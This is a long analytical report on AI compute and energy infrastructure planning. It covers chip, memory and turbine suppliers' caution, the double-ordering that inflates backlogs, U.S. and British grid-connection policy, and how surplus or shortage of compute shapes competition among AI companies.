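AI companies commit to compute a year or two ahead. The manufacturers that supply them must plan further ahead, and they expect slower growth. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips for designers such as Nvidia. In January 2026 it forecast that its revenue from AI processors would grow 55 to 60 percent a year from 2024 to 2029 (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). A month later, Amodei estimated that the AI industry's construction would triple every year.

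### Why suppliers are cautious

A chip factory has to run nearly full for years to repay its cost. In an invented example, a factory costs $20 billion to build and sells $8 billion of chips a year when full. Running it costs $3 billion a year, and barely less when part of it is idle.

| Conditions | Revenue, $ billion a year | Left after running costs, $ billion a year | Years to repay the factory |
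|---|---|---|---|
| Full, at the planned price | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 70% full | 5.6 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| 70% full, prices 20% lower | 4.5 | 1.5 | 13.5 |

If the company orders the factory in early 2027 and construction takes three years, it will recover its money in early 2034 at best. Customers' orders for 2027 and 2028 are a poor guide to demand in 2034, and in the worst case the machines would probably be obsolete by the time the company recovered its money.

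A shortage also costs a supplier less than it costs its customers, because many of them will wait. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in July that it takes about five years to move from one technology partner to another (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)).

Under the newsvendor rule, a company should build less if its customers will wait, even if its margins and demand forecast stay the same. The AI company in the earlier example made $2 on each $1 of compute its customers wanted and lost $1 on each $1 they didn't, so it aimed for a two-thirds chance of having enough. Suppose a chip maker has the same margins, but three quarters of the customers it can't serve come back later. Each $1 of capacity it is short then costs it an average of $0.50 in lost profit instead of $2, so its target falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third.

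A long shortage attracts competitors, which limits how cautious manufacturers can be. Wei said on TSMC's October earnings call that the company had no intention of leaving business to others, according to a Chinese account of the call (Zhang 2026, *台积电法说会*).

### How TSMC sets its spending

TSMC estimates demand both from the top down, using the overall market, and from the bottom up, using customers' product plans. It begins working with customers at least two to three years before production.

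When an analyst asked in January about an AI bubble, Wei said he was "very nervous" too, and that careless spending would be "a big disaster". He had spent three or four months questioning TSMC's customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances. He said he didn't know whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row.

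By July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip before then. He also explained why he discounts what customers tell him. He believed each one was honest about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is aggressive. For example, if three AI companies each sincerely expect to win half the market, their combined orders will be for 50% more chips than the market needs.

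TSMC therefore checks the buildings, locations and server racks of the data centers its chips are meant for, so that the chips don't end up in storage, much as a utility screens the projects in its pipeline. This is probably more reliable than asking buyers, because a cloud company that wants more chips has little reason to tell its chip maker that it may lack the power to run them. In January, cloud companies told Wei that they had arranged their power supply five or six years earlier and that chips were the bottleneck. BNEF has since forecast that chip sales will outpace the data centers available to house them.

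| Date in 2026 | Planned 2026 investment | Forecast 2026 revenue growth |
|---|---|---|
| January | $52–56 billion | Close to 30% |
| July | $60–64 billion | Slightly above 40% |
| October | $60–64 billion | About 44% |

Between January and October, the midpoint of TSMC's investment plan rose by 15 percent and the revenue forecast by about 11 percent. The company is thus investing roughly in step with its sales, at about 35 cents per dollar of this year's expected revenue. In October it said it was too early to give an investment figure for 2027. Zhang reports that analysts' estimates average $75 billion and that UBS's is $90 billion.

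The company plans 13 factories in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six elsewhere. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Wei gave no schedule and said the timing would depend on the market, so the company has kept some freedom to slow down.

TSMC takes five to seven years to bring a new generation of chips from development to mass production, but it can add a factory for an existing generation much faster. In October it announced one in Tainan, Taiwan, where it expects mass production in the first half of 2028. It is also converting machines from its 5-nanometer generation to make newer 3-nanometer chips, which is faster still but reduces the supply of 5-nanometer chips.

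Finished processors then need advanced packaging, which joins them to memory chips in a single unit. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was tight enough to limit customers' growth. Packaging, testing and related work get only 10 to 20 percent of the 2026 budget. Wei welcomed competing packaging technology, since TSMC earns most of its money from making chips. In October, he said he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow because customers were still raising their requests, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

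### The memory cycle

Memory chips hold the data that processors work on. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of them, and customers can usually replace one maker's chips with another's. When chips are scarce, prices rise sharply, so all three companies expand, and their new factories open at about the same time. Because the factories are already paid for, each company keeps selling at any price above its running costs, and prices collapse. The companies then cut investment, which leads to the next shortage.

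The last bust came after the pandemic, when people bought fewer computers and phones and manufacturers used up their stockpiled chips. Micron's annual results show that its revenue fell from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023, a slightly bigger drop than in the worst row of the factory example. It went from a profit of $8.7 billion to a loss of $5.8 billion. Micron cut its investment by about 40 percent, which left it with less new capacity when AI demand took off.

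AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks chips to move data faster. Micron has estimated that making a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A factory line that switches to it therefore makes about one gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory in place of every three gigabytes of ordinary memory.

The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in December 2026. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 percent in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent. Total spending on phones would then rise by about 11 percent. The average price rises partly because fewer cheap phones will be sold. IDC expects shipments of about 180 million phones priced under $200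 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025.

TSMC's second-quarter results show the same squeeze. Smartphone revenue fell by 4 percent, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose by 20 percent. Wei blamed rising component prices for weak consumer demand. He also said he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, compared with 67.7 percent at TSMC. He could raise prices too, but said customers couldn't survive fourfold or fivefold increases. TSMC therefore chooses which customers get its scarce chips, whereas scarce memory goes to the customers who pay the most, and phone buyers lose out.

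Phone buyers would soften the effect of a fall in AI demand on memory makers. If data centers needed less memory, makers could return some lines to ordinary chips, and cheaper memory would bring back customers who had put off buying a phone.

### Moving the risk to buyers

A memory maker can expand with less risk if buyers sign long-term agreements to purchase a set quantity over several years and pay part of the price in advance. If buyers prepaid $6 billion toward the hypothetical $20 billion factory and all backed out on the day it opened, the maker would lose $14 billion instead of $20 billion, and the buyers would lose the other $6 billion.

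A prepayment protects the supplier more than a promised purchase quantity does. If the market price falls well below the contract price, a large buyer will press to renegotiate, and a supplier that needs the buyer's next order may agree. Getting back money already paid is much harder. The buyer, however, risks the supplier delivering late or failing after it has spent the prepayment.

These agreements help the buyers who sign them but tighten the market for everyone else. When half the capacity is under contract, a 10 percent cut in total output that spares the contracts becomes a 20 percent cut for the remaining customers.

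### Gas turbines and transformers

Turbine makers also remember a glut. When Siemens announced thousands of job cuts in November 2017, it estimated worldwide demand for large gas turbines at about 110 a year and manufacturers' capacity at about 400. By then, utilities that had delayed their orders could choose among suppliers that badly needed work.

The position has now reversed. GE Vernova (2026) reported in July that it was on track to reach an output rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter, and it plans to produce 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. According to its October results, its backlog, including reservations, grew from 116 to 122 GW during that quarter, and it expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year. Filling 122 GW at the planned output would take until about the middle of 2031. Penrod reports that Siemens Energy booked 15 GW of new turbine orders in a single quarter.

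GE Vernova's new orders are slowing, according to *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026), but they still exceed output. If the company shipped about 5 GW in each quarter, its new orders and reservations fell from roughly 21 GW in the second quarter to 11 GW in the third. That is still more than twice what it shipped, so the queue is still growing.

The company has the money to expand faster. It ended September with $16.8 billion in cash, after returning $5.7 billion to shareholders in the first nine months of 2026. In October its board doubled the limit on share buybacks to $20 billion. It also agreed to buy Trench Group, which makes high-voltage grid equipment, for $9 billion. The company says higher prices have improved the profit margin on its backlog. A manufacturer that expanded quickly would give up some of that price increase and risk another slump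 like the one in 2017. Shortages of parts and skilled workers may also slow expansion.

Mitsubishi Power, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy are expanding, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market, according to Sonal Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026).

Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030, the same proportion as GE Vernova's planned increase in turbines. Both work out to about 11 percent a year. GE Vernova's electrical equipment business, which includes transformers, took more than $5 billion of orders from data centers in the first half of 2026, over twice its total for all of 2025.

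### How double-ordering hides true demand

Backlogs overstate demand when buyers order more than they need. Suppose chip buyers need 100 units a month and the maker can produce 80, so it fills 80 percent of each order. Buyers then order 125, expecting to get 100. The maker can now fill only 64 percent of each order, so buyers raise their orders to 156. Demand appears to have grown by 56 percent, although buyers still need only 100 units a month.

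The error grows as it moves up the supply chain. A maker that treats the 156 as real demand orders machines for another 76 units a month, when machines for 20 would be enough. Its machine supplier then receives orders for nearly four times what is needed and may enlarge its own factory. Once the new chip capacity opens, buyers can get everything they order, so they cancel the excess, leaving 36 percent of the maker's capacity idle.

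Longer delivery times inflate backlogs even without double-ordering. A buyer that uses 10 units a month and waits six months for delivery has 60 units on order. If the wait grows to twelve months, it needs 120 on order to keep using 10 a month.

Economists call this growing distortion the bullwhip effect. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, suggested that a manufacturer short of goods should divide them according to past sales instead of current orders, so that customers have no reason to exaggerate their orders. This rule works less well in AI, where a new company with few past purchases may have the greatest need. Charging for cancellation also helps, but the deposit has to be large, and the Kentucky utilities' turbine reservation cost them less than 2 percent of the plant's price.

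Duplicate data center requests for power can become duplicate turbine orders. If a developer asks three utilities for power and two of them reserve a turbine, the manufacturer records two sales for one campus. No one outside the manufacturers can say how common this is. If a fifth of GE Vernova's 122 GW of orders disappeared, its factories would run out of work around autumn 2030, only about nine months earlier than they otherwise would. If half disappeared, they would run out in the first half of 2029.

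### What suppliers' caution means for planners

Manufacturers expand slowly, which limits how much the whole country can overbuild. Supplying every large load proposed to Georgia Power, more than 68 GW in total, would take all of GE Vernova's turbine output for over three years at 20 GW a year. BNEF expects American data center capacity to grow about 2.5-fold between the end of 2025 and 2030, while the turbine and transformer makers plan to grow 1.5-fold. Solar panels, batteries and existing plants can fill part of the difference, and data centers are only some of these manufacturers' customers, but opening every announced project on time would still require equipment that no one has agreed to make.

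The cap does not protect an individual utility from overbuilding. A utility with reservations for 3 GW of turbines can still build 3 GW for customers who never arrive, even when turbines are scarce elsewhere. While turbines are scarce, this mistake costs less because the utility can probably sell its place in the queue. Before signing a reservation, it should therefore ask for the right to transfer it.

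Underbuilding is harder to fix. A utility that finds in 2028 that it needs another gas plant will join a turbine queue that already runs into 2031. Offering a higher price may move it ahead of another buyer, but that buyer will then go short, because the higher price adds no turbines that year.

TSMC will open new factories and GE Vernova will increase its output between 2027 and 2030. If AI demand weakens then, the wait for equipment could shrink quickly, as it did before 2017, and a utility that locked in a high price for 2031 could pay far more than one that waited. If a manufacturer sells reservations without a fixed price, a utility can keep its place in the queue and still benefit if prices fall, provided it can afford to pay more if they rise.

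## What governments can do

Governments can change what planners know, who may connect to the grid, and who pays when a forecast is wrong, though they order few chips or turbines themselves. Most of the new rules were still unsettled in early December 2026.

### Making the pipeline visible

Pennsylvania's Load Forecast Accountability Act of November 2025 prohibits counting the same data center twice and has the state's Public Utility Commission (PUC) review the load forecasts that utilities send to PJM. The need for this review was clear by April 2025, when PPL told the commission that it had more than 9 GW of requests in advanced stages, compared with a summer peak of 7.5 GW, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *New Pennsylvania Law Aims to Protect Ratepayers from Speculative Data Center Demand*.

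The first review, the Pennsylvania PUC's *Electricity Load Forecast Accountability Annual Report* (2026), shows that load forecasts depend heavily on how projects are screened. Utilities in the state expected to add 15,619 MW of peak load by 2030, about half of their combined 2024 peak, but PJM accepted only 6,123 MW of that. The utilities used different rules for how fast a data center fills up, how much of its requested capacity it will use, and whether to count customers without contracts.

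The commission found no double-counting, but it checked only "firm" loads (those with signed commitments) within Pennsylvania. Duplicates are more likely among unsigned requests and across state lines. The commission also couldn't judge whether past forecasts of firm load had been accurate, because PJM didn't show the effect of data centers separately until 2023.

The commission suggests that utilities consider including only firm load in the forecasts they send PJM. That would suit PJM's capacity auctions, which look up to three years ahead, but not planning transmission lines that take ten years.

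PJM now also requires utilities to ask large customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere, and to give state regulators a chance to comment (PJM, 2026). A developer may not answer truthfully, so regulators also need to compare contracts. The law firm Klehr Harrison reports in *State House Approves Commonwealth’s First Major Data Center Regulatory Framework* that Pennsylvania's House has passed a bill requiring utilities to file every large-load service agreement with the commission, but the firm considered its chances in the Senate uncertain. New Jersey legislators have proposed a forecast law much like Pennsylvania's (The Record Online, *New Jersey, Pennsylvania retool power load forecasting oversight*).

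Planners also need to know what happened to old projects. The US Department of Energy urged PJM to track continuously whether each project opens, shrinks, is delayed or is cancelled, so that the right customers pay for new power plants (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Pennsylvania requires data centers to report their electricity use every year, according to the trade publication ESG Dive. After a few years, planners could use such records to test their discounts against actual outcomes, as ERCOT did in Texas. Disclosure can remove duplicates and improve completion rates, but it can't show how much AI people will want in 2035.

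### Federal connection rules

In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider national rules for customers above 20 MW. FERC sought comments on whether these customers should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, and whether engineers could study flexible customers within 60 days.

FERC chose to act region by region, and in June 2026 it ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their rules or propose new ones. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, suggests a threshold of 50 MW and asks for clear study procedures, a standard agreement for recovering upgrade costs, and a service for customers willing to limit their use. The agreement would reduce the risk that other customers pay for a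 stranded line, and the flexible service would reduce the harm from a shortage. FERC told PJM to avoid disrupting existing commercial arrangements, so the reforms will do little about projects that have already signed.

PJM proposed a stricter plan, under which the largest new loads would have had to bring new capacity, rely on PJM's emergency purchase, or accept power cuts when the region ran short (Data Center Frontier, *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*). FERC rejected most of it on October 9, finding that the plan for cuts intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM's market monitor had wanted to go further and keep large loads waiting until there was enough capacity and transmission for them, but FERC denied its related complaint, RTO Insider reports. Such a rule would protect other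 customers from shortages, but it would not give anyone a reason to order the missing power plants unless the waiting customers paid for them.

All six operators filed proposals in mid-November. PJM's would study power plants and large loads together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investment newsletter, describes other terms:

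- PJM's flexible customers would have to cut their use within five minutes of an instruction. Missing one would bring a 120-day suspension, and missing a second would end the service.
- MISO would charge a nonrefundable $250,000 application fee, and customers would pay for upgrades even if they never built.
- The Southwest Power Pool would limit the upgrade costs that its whole region shares to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less.

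PJM's penalty is large enough to matter. At the earlier figure of $9 billion a year of revenue per gigawatt, a 1 GW campus with no other supply would lose about $3 billion in a 120-day suspension. MISO's fee is much weaker, at 25 cents per kilowatt for the same campus, so the duty to pay for upgrades will be the main deterrent to speculative requests. The Southwest Power Pool's $25 million limit is the same for every campus of 50 MW or more, so a 1 GW campus would get no more help from the region than a 50 MW one.

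Large customers and consumer advocates both object to parts of the reforms. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large electricity buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that PJM's joint review would slow connections. A joint review can cause delays because engineers may have to redo the results for other projects when a large one drops out. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that advocates from five states complain that FERC's June order left open how PJM would divide the cost of network upgrades. FERC normally has 60 days to act on filings like these, so the first decisions are due around mid-January.

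### Texas and Britain

Most of Texas is outside FERC's control over transmission, so the state wrote its own law. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, applies to new loads of 75 MW or more. Developers must show that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. They don't have to disclose requests in other states, so a project proposed in both Texas and Ohio would still appear on both states' lists of requests.

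ERCOT used to study large loads one at a time. When a project withdrew, or a new one appeared nearby, earlier results could become useless. In 2026 it has been moving to batch studies, in which engineers consider a group of projects together and divide the available capacity among them. This makes it easier to see what a whole cluster of campuses would need, but if half the projects are speculative, the engineers will plan lines for campuses that never open.

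Britain went further and reordered its queue by need. Its grid operator, NESO, stopped serving power projects in order of application and gave priority to those ready to build that fitted the government's energy plan. In December 2025 it cut the queue from more than 700 GW, mostly generation and storage, to 283 GW. The same test is harder to apply to data centers, because the government has targets for wind and solar power that tell officials when there is enough of each, but nobody knows how much computing Britain will need.

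### Buying capacity before customers arrive

PJM's emergency purchase is the most direct American attempt to deal with underbuilding. According to PJM (2026), the grid operator now hopes to open bidding on March 1, 2027, five months later than planned. It would sign contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. At that price, the original target of 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. Jefferies analysts think PJM may need only 630 MW, which would cut the 15-year total to about $1.9 billion.

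Long contracts shift risk from developers to the region's electricity customers. A developer gets a fixed income instead of having to guess capacity prices in 2040, and customers pay for the plant even if it isn't needed. Power Magazine reports that PJM would charge the companies that supply retail customers, and that states would decide which customers ultimately pay. Households in a state without a strong large-load tariff could therefore pay for a data center boom.

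PJM's amended plan would divide the cost according to each area's growth in firm large loads between summer 2026 and the 2028–2029 delivery year. Until now, a high forecast has mostly helped a utility justify construction, while the cost of scarcity was spread across the whole region. Under the plan, a utility that reported more growth would pay a larger share, so it would have a reason to forecast more carefully. But some utilities might report too little growth, and PJM would then buy too little capacity.

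### Loan guarantees and public compute

Governments can also lend, or promise to repay lenders if a borrower can't. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by the utility AEP to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. The guarantee lowers AEP's interest costs. Many kinds of customers will use the lines, whatever happens to AI demand.

A guarantee for a plant that serves one data center is riskier. Suppose a developer borrows $800 million to build a $1 billion power plant, and the government guarantees the loan. If the data center fails and the plant sells for $400 million, taxpayers owe the lenders the other $400 million. With a 10 percent chance of failure, the guarantee's expected cost is $40 million, which the government could charge the developer as a fee.

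Ten such guarantees would have an expected cost of $400 million. If the projects were independent, the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten billion. If all ten depended on the same boom, it could be close to 10 percent, and taxpayers would owe $4 billion at once. Lenders would also have less reason to check whether the data center had a tenant. Guaranteeing only part of the loan would preserve some of that incentive, because lenders could still lose money.

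The European Union is supporting data centers themselves. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November that Europe plans to build seven large AI computing centers, called "gigafactories", for about €30 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*). Even at $1.20 to the euro, that would pay for only about 0.8 GW at Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt. The plan is too small to cause Europe to overbuild its grid, but its backers could still lose a lot of money if customers arrived late.

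Local governments and companies in China, many of them new to the business, have already built far more computing capacity than customers wanted. They did so after the 2022 launch of "East Data, West Computing," a program that designated eight national computing hubs, partly to move work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap land and power. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that as much as 80 percent of the newly built capacity was unused. That July, Reuters reported that data centers were running at only about 20 to 30 percent of capacity and that Beijing was planning a network to sell the surplus.

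These rough estimates predate the past year's growth in AI use, so the surplus has probably shrunk. They still show that the government could not create demand by choosing a location. Some centers were too far from users to respond quickly, and others had chips suited to training models when customers mainly wanted to run them. The western power lines and buildings may still become useful, but chips that sat idle for two years will have lost much of their value.

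### Local consent

American voters have also become a constraint on construction. On November 3 they sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local measures that CNBC counted in ten states (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), and opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

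*Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that the energy analytics firm Orennia estimates 191 GW of planned data center capacity faces new risk after the elections, with the most exposure in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is four times the country's capacity at the end of 2025 and more than BNEF expects in 2030. Much of it would therefore not have opened by 2030 anyway, so a planner shouldn't subtract 191 GW from a forecast that already discounts weak projects.

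Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to come online (Martucci 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*). That estimate may already account for local opposition. The concentration in three states is the bigger concern, because one change in a state's politics could stop many of a utility's projects at once, and the utility might already have ordered power plants for them.

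States could require local approval before a utility counts a project as firm. A town that opposes a campus would then reject it before the utility orders equipment, rather than two years later, when a rejection would leave a stranded asset. A moratorium with a fixed end does less damage than an open-ended threat of one. The one-year pause that New York was considering in June is shorter than the time needed to build most power plants and lines, so a utility could keep securing land and permits during it.

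### Should a state overbuild on purpose?

A state might pay for more grid capacity than its utilities think they need, as insurance against a shortage. The example utility builds 3 GW and holds options on 3 GW more. Customers will use a fourth gigawatt only if they need 6 GW, which is one of three equally likely levels of demand and so has a 33 percent chance. The table shows how high that chance has to be before building the fourth gigawatt now is cheaper than holding an option on it.

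| Assumption | Build now if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| Later capacity arrives on time | 73% |
| Later capacity is late for half the period | 49% |
| Also, a missing gigawatt costs $1.20 billion a year instead of $0.60 billion | 29% |

If a shortage costs what the utility estimates, holding the option is cheaper than building the gigawatt, even if equipment arrives late. A state could reasonably use a higher estimate, because it also cares about other businesses, lost tax revenue and the prices everyone in the region pays. If its estimate is twice the utility's, it should build the gigawatt.

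Supporters can add that a state could use spare capacity to retire old plants, connect new factories or electrify heating and transport. The case for building early is strongest for long transmission lines, because they take too long to build once a boom has begun.

Having a state build spare capacity has several drawbacks. A governor deciding where to put it may favor a region that needs jobs over one where developers want to build data centers. Unless the state refuses to connect new customers, a campus that would have gone elsewhere may come and use up the reserve. When turbines are scarce, a state that orders extra ones mostly takes them from another buyer. And in the example, each gigawatt that no one ever needs costs $10 billion over 40 years.

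There is a good case for deliberate overbuilding of routes, permits, substation sites and lines that many customers could use. In the earlier example, making an old line ready for a higher voltage paid off if the chance of needing the extra gigawatt was at least 5 to 11 percent. The case is much weaker for a power plant beside a single campus, and there is almost no case for overbuilding chips. A state could recover some of the cost by charging each large customer that uses the reserve. In a bust, however, few of those customers would arrive, and taxpayers would cover the cost just as tax revenue from the industry was falling.

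## How overbuilding and underbuilding affect the AI race

A state that pays for spare capacity hopes to attract AI companies, and those companies compete with one another. The newsvendor rule does not account for this competition because it takes a company's demand as given. But a rival with more chips may win the company's customers or train a better model first. Competition therefore changes how much each company orders and when, and the resulting surplus or shortage changes how fast the industry develops AI.

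### Why competitors build early

A company with no rivals can wait for more information before it invests, and in the earlier example it waited until a project was worth twice its cost. *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) models several companies that expand in one market, each taking account of the others. These companies invest when a project is worth barely more than it costs.

If the price elasticity of demand is a constant ε and n identical companies share the market, each adds capacity once its value exceeds its cost by this fraction:

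margin = 1 / (nε − 1)

| Companies | Margin at an elasticity of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 10 | 7% |

A new data center lowers the price of computing for everyone who sells it. A monopolist bears the whole resulting loss on existing sales, while one of ten equal companies bears only a tenth, so companies in a crowded industry will build at thinner margins. At a margin of 7 percent, a small forecasting error turns the project into a loss, which makes a crowded industry more likely to overbuild.

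In Grenadier's model, no company gains a lasting advantage by building first. An invented example shows the effect of adding one. Two AI companies can each build one data center for $40 billion, either now or in a year, when they will know whether demand is strong or weak. The two outcomes are equally likely. A strong market is worth $200 billion in total and a weak one $40 billion. If both companies build at the same time, they split the market. If only one builds now, it keeps 70 percent of a strong market or all of a weak one, because the other company won't build if demand is weak. If both wait, they lose a year of sales, and a strong market is worth $180 billion.

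| Average profit, $ billion | B builds now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds now** | A 20, B 20 | A 50, B 10 |
| **A waits** | A 10, B 50 | A 25, B 25 |

A earns more by building now whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and earn $20 billion each, although they would have earned $25 billion each by waiting. If the market turns out weak, they will have spent $80 billion to earn $40 billion.

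This result depends on how much of the market the early builder keeps. If it kept less than 60 percent, a company whose rival had already ordered would earn more by waiting, and only one of the two would build early.

Companies can also choose how early to order. In the example, the first builder earns $40 billion more than the second, so each company would accept up to $40 billion in extra costs, such as the cost of leaving machines idle for years, to be first. The economists Steg and Thijssen note that in Fudenberg and Tirole's classic model of this contest, no company ends up gaining from moving first.

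Rivals sometimes delay investment. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a result by Weeds in which two rivals both wait if the outcome is uncertain enough. A company may also prefer to let a rival make the expensive mistakes and then copy what worked. Neither reason is strong when chips are scarce, because a company that waits may be unable to buy any.

### What executives say and spend

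In 2024 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told analysts that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically higher than overinvesting", the NZ Herald reported. In February 2026 he said that capacity was what kept Alphabet's leaders up at night (Gairola, 2026, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai Says AI Capacity Is What 'Keeps Us Up'*). Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, argued in October that companies must invest for long-term growth, saying, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

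OpenAI sent its investors a memo in spring 2026 with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", according to Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The memo put 2025 capacity at 1.9 GW for OpenAI and 1.4 GW for Anthropic, and gave OpenAI's target as 30 GW by 2030. 22V Research now expects Anthropic to pass 30 GW by the end of the decade as well. Anthropic could be matching its rival, but its sales had also grown much faster than it planned, which would have led to similar orders even without the rivalry.

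Executives make these statements to the investors who pay for the spending, so the statements show how companies justify their orders, not whether the orders are wise. Alphabet did spend $91.4 billion in 2025, and it expects to more than double that to between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026 (Shontell, 2026, *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*).

Shontell also reports the opposing view of Chris Wood, global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies. Wood thinks the boom will most likely lead to massive capital destruction in the United States in the long term, because cheap Chinese models that anyone can download will make AI models interchangeable. In the two-company example, if interchangeable models led customers to switch freely, the early builder's share would fall from 70 percent toward half, and a company would do better to let its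 rival build first.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which evaluates whether AI is in a financial bubble, describes the cloud companies' spending as partly defensive, since a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. Such spending can be rational for each company and still earn a poor return, as when both companies in the example build now.

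### What a surplus does

If demand falls short, a company can use its spare chips for research. In Amodei's simplified model, halving demand left the company with 50 percent more compute for research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much this would speed up AI development. It models competing labs as they progress from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when half of all compute goes to research. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, so by the model's formula, raising the share from 50 to 75 percent shortens the period to about 16 months. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so these figures are not forecasts.

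A surplus also lowers the price of renting chips, which lets new competitors in. Training a model that needs 20 million chip-hours costs $80 million at $4 per chip-hour and $20 million at $1. More competitors may speed up the race. In Gan's model, each lab has more reason to hurry when there are more labs, because it bears a smaller share of the danger its speed creates.

Companies that borrowed to build still have to make their payments when prices fall. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives a simple test of whether a project pays for itself:

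yearly revenue ≥ (construction cost / useful life) + running costs + (cost of capital × money invested)

A company that spends $44 billion on a gigawatt must earn $12.3 billion a year before running costs, assuming capital at 8 percent and a five-year life. If the equipment is useful for only three years, it must earn $18.2 billion a year. Shontell reports that, by some estimates, private lenders have more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, often small cloud operators and companies created for a single project. Borrowers that must cover such costs have a strong reason to release models sooner and sell them harder. This argument is based on incentives, and one case is evidence against it. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of compute commitments and still delayed training a model in November.

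If the surplus turned into a bust, independent AI labs would be among the most exposed, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). In the scenario model of *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), data centers delivered in 2027 survive every pricing pattern tested, while those delivered in 2026 and those delivered in 2028 and 2029 each fail under one. A company that orders a campus in December 2026 will probably receive it between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, which falls mostly in the exposed 2028-2029 period.

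A bust would slow the surviving companies too if lenders stopped financing new capacity. Gan's model assumes that compute doubles every six months. If compute stopped growing at the start, the 18 months would become about 32.

### The fiber-optic glut

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable in the United States than customers needed. Many in the industry repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling roughly once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and 8-fold at the second. Better equipment also let each existing fiber carry much more data. Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, though accounting fraud contributed to WorldCom's failure.

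The fiber surplus pushed prices down, the companies that had borrowed heavily failed, and new owners then bought networks for a small fraction of what they had cost. The builders had gained little from being first. The bust cut spending on new cable and hurt equipment makers, but internet use kept growing because the cables were already in the ground. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* compares AI with this buildout, in which the fiber proved useful later but the timing and financing were wrong.

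Idle chips lose value quickly, but data center buildings, grid connections, and transmission lines are more like fiber-optic cable, which can sit unused for years and still be useful. After an AI bust, the next owners would probably get cheap sites with power already connected, then buy new chips to put in them.

### What a shortage does

In late 2026 the evidence pointed to a shortage of computing power. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was "largely sold out through 2027", according to its chief executive, and that prices for its older Nvidia chips rose 30 to 50 percent in a single quarter. Oracle had 97.9 percent of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20 percent higher. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't contradict Wood's warning, which concerns the long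 run.

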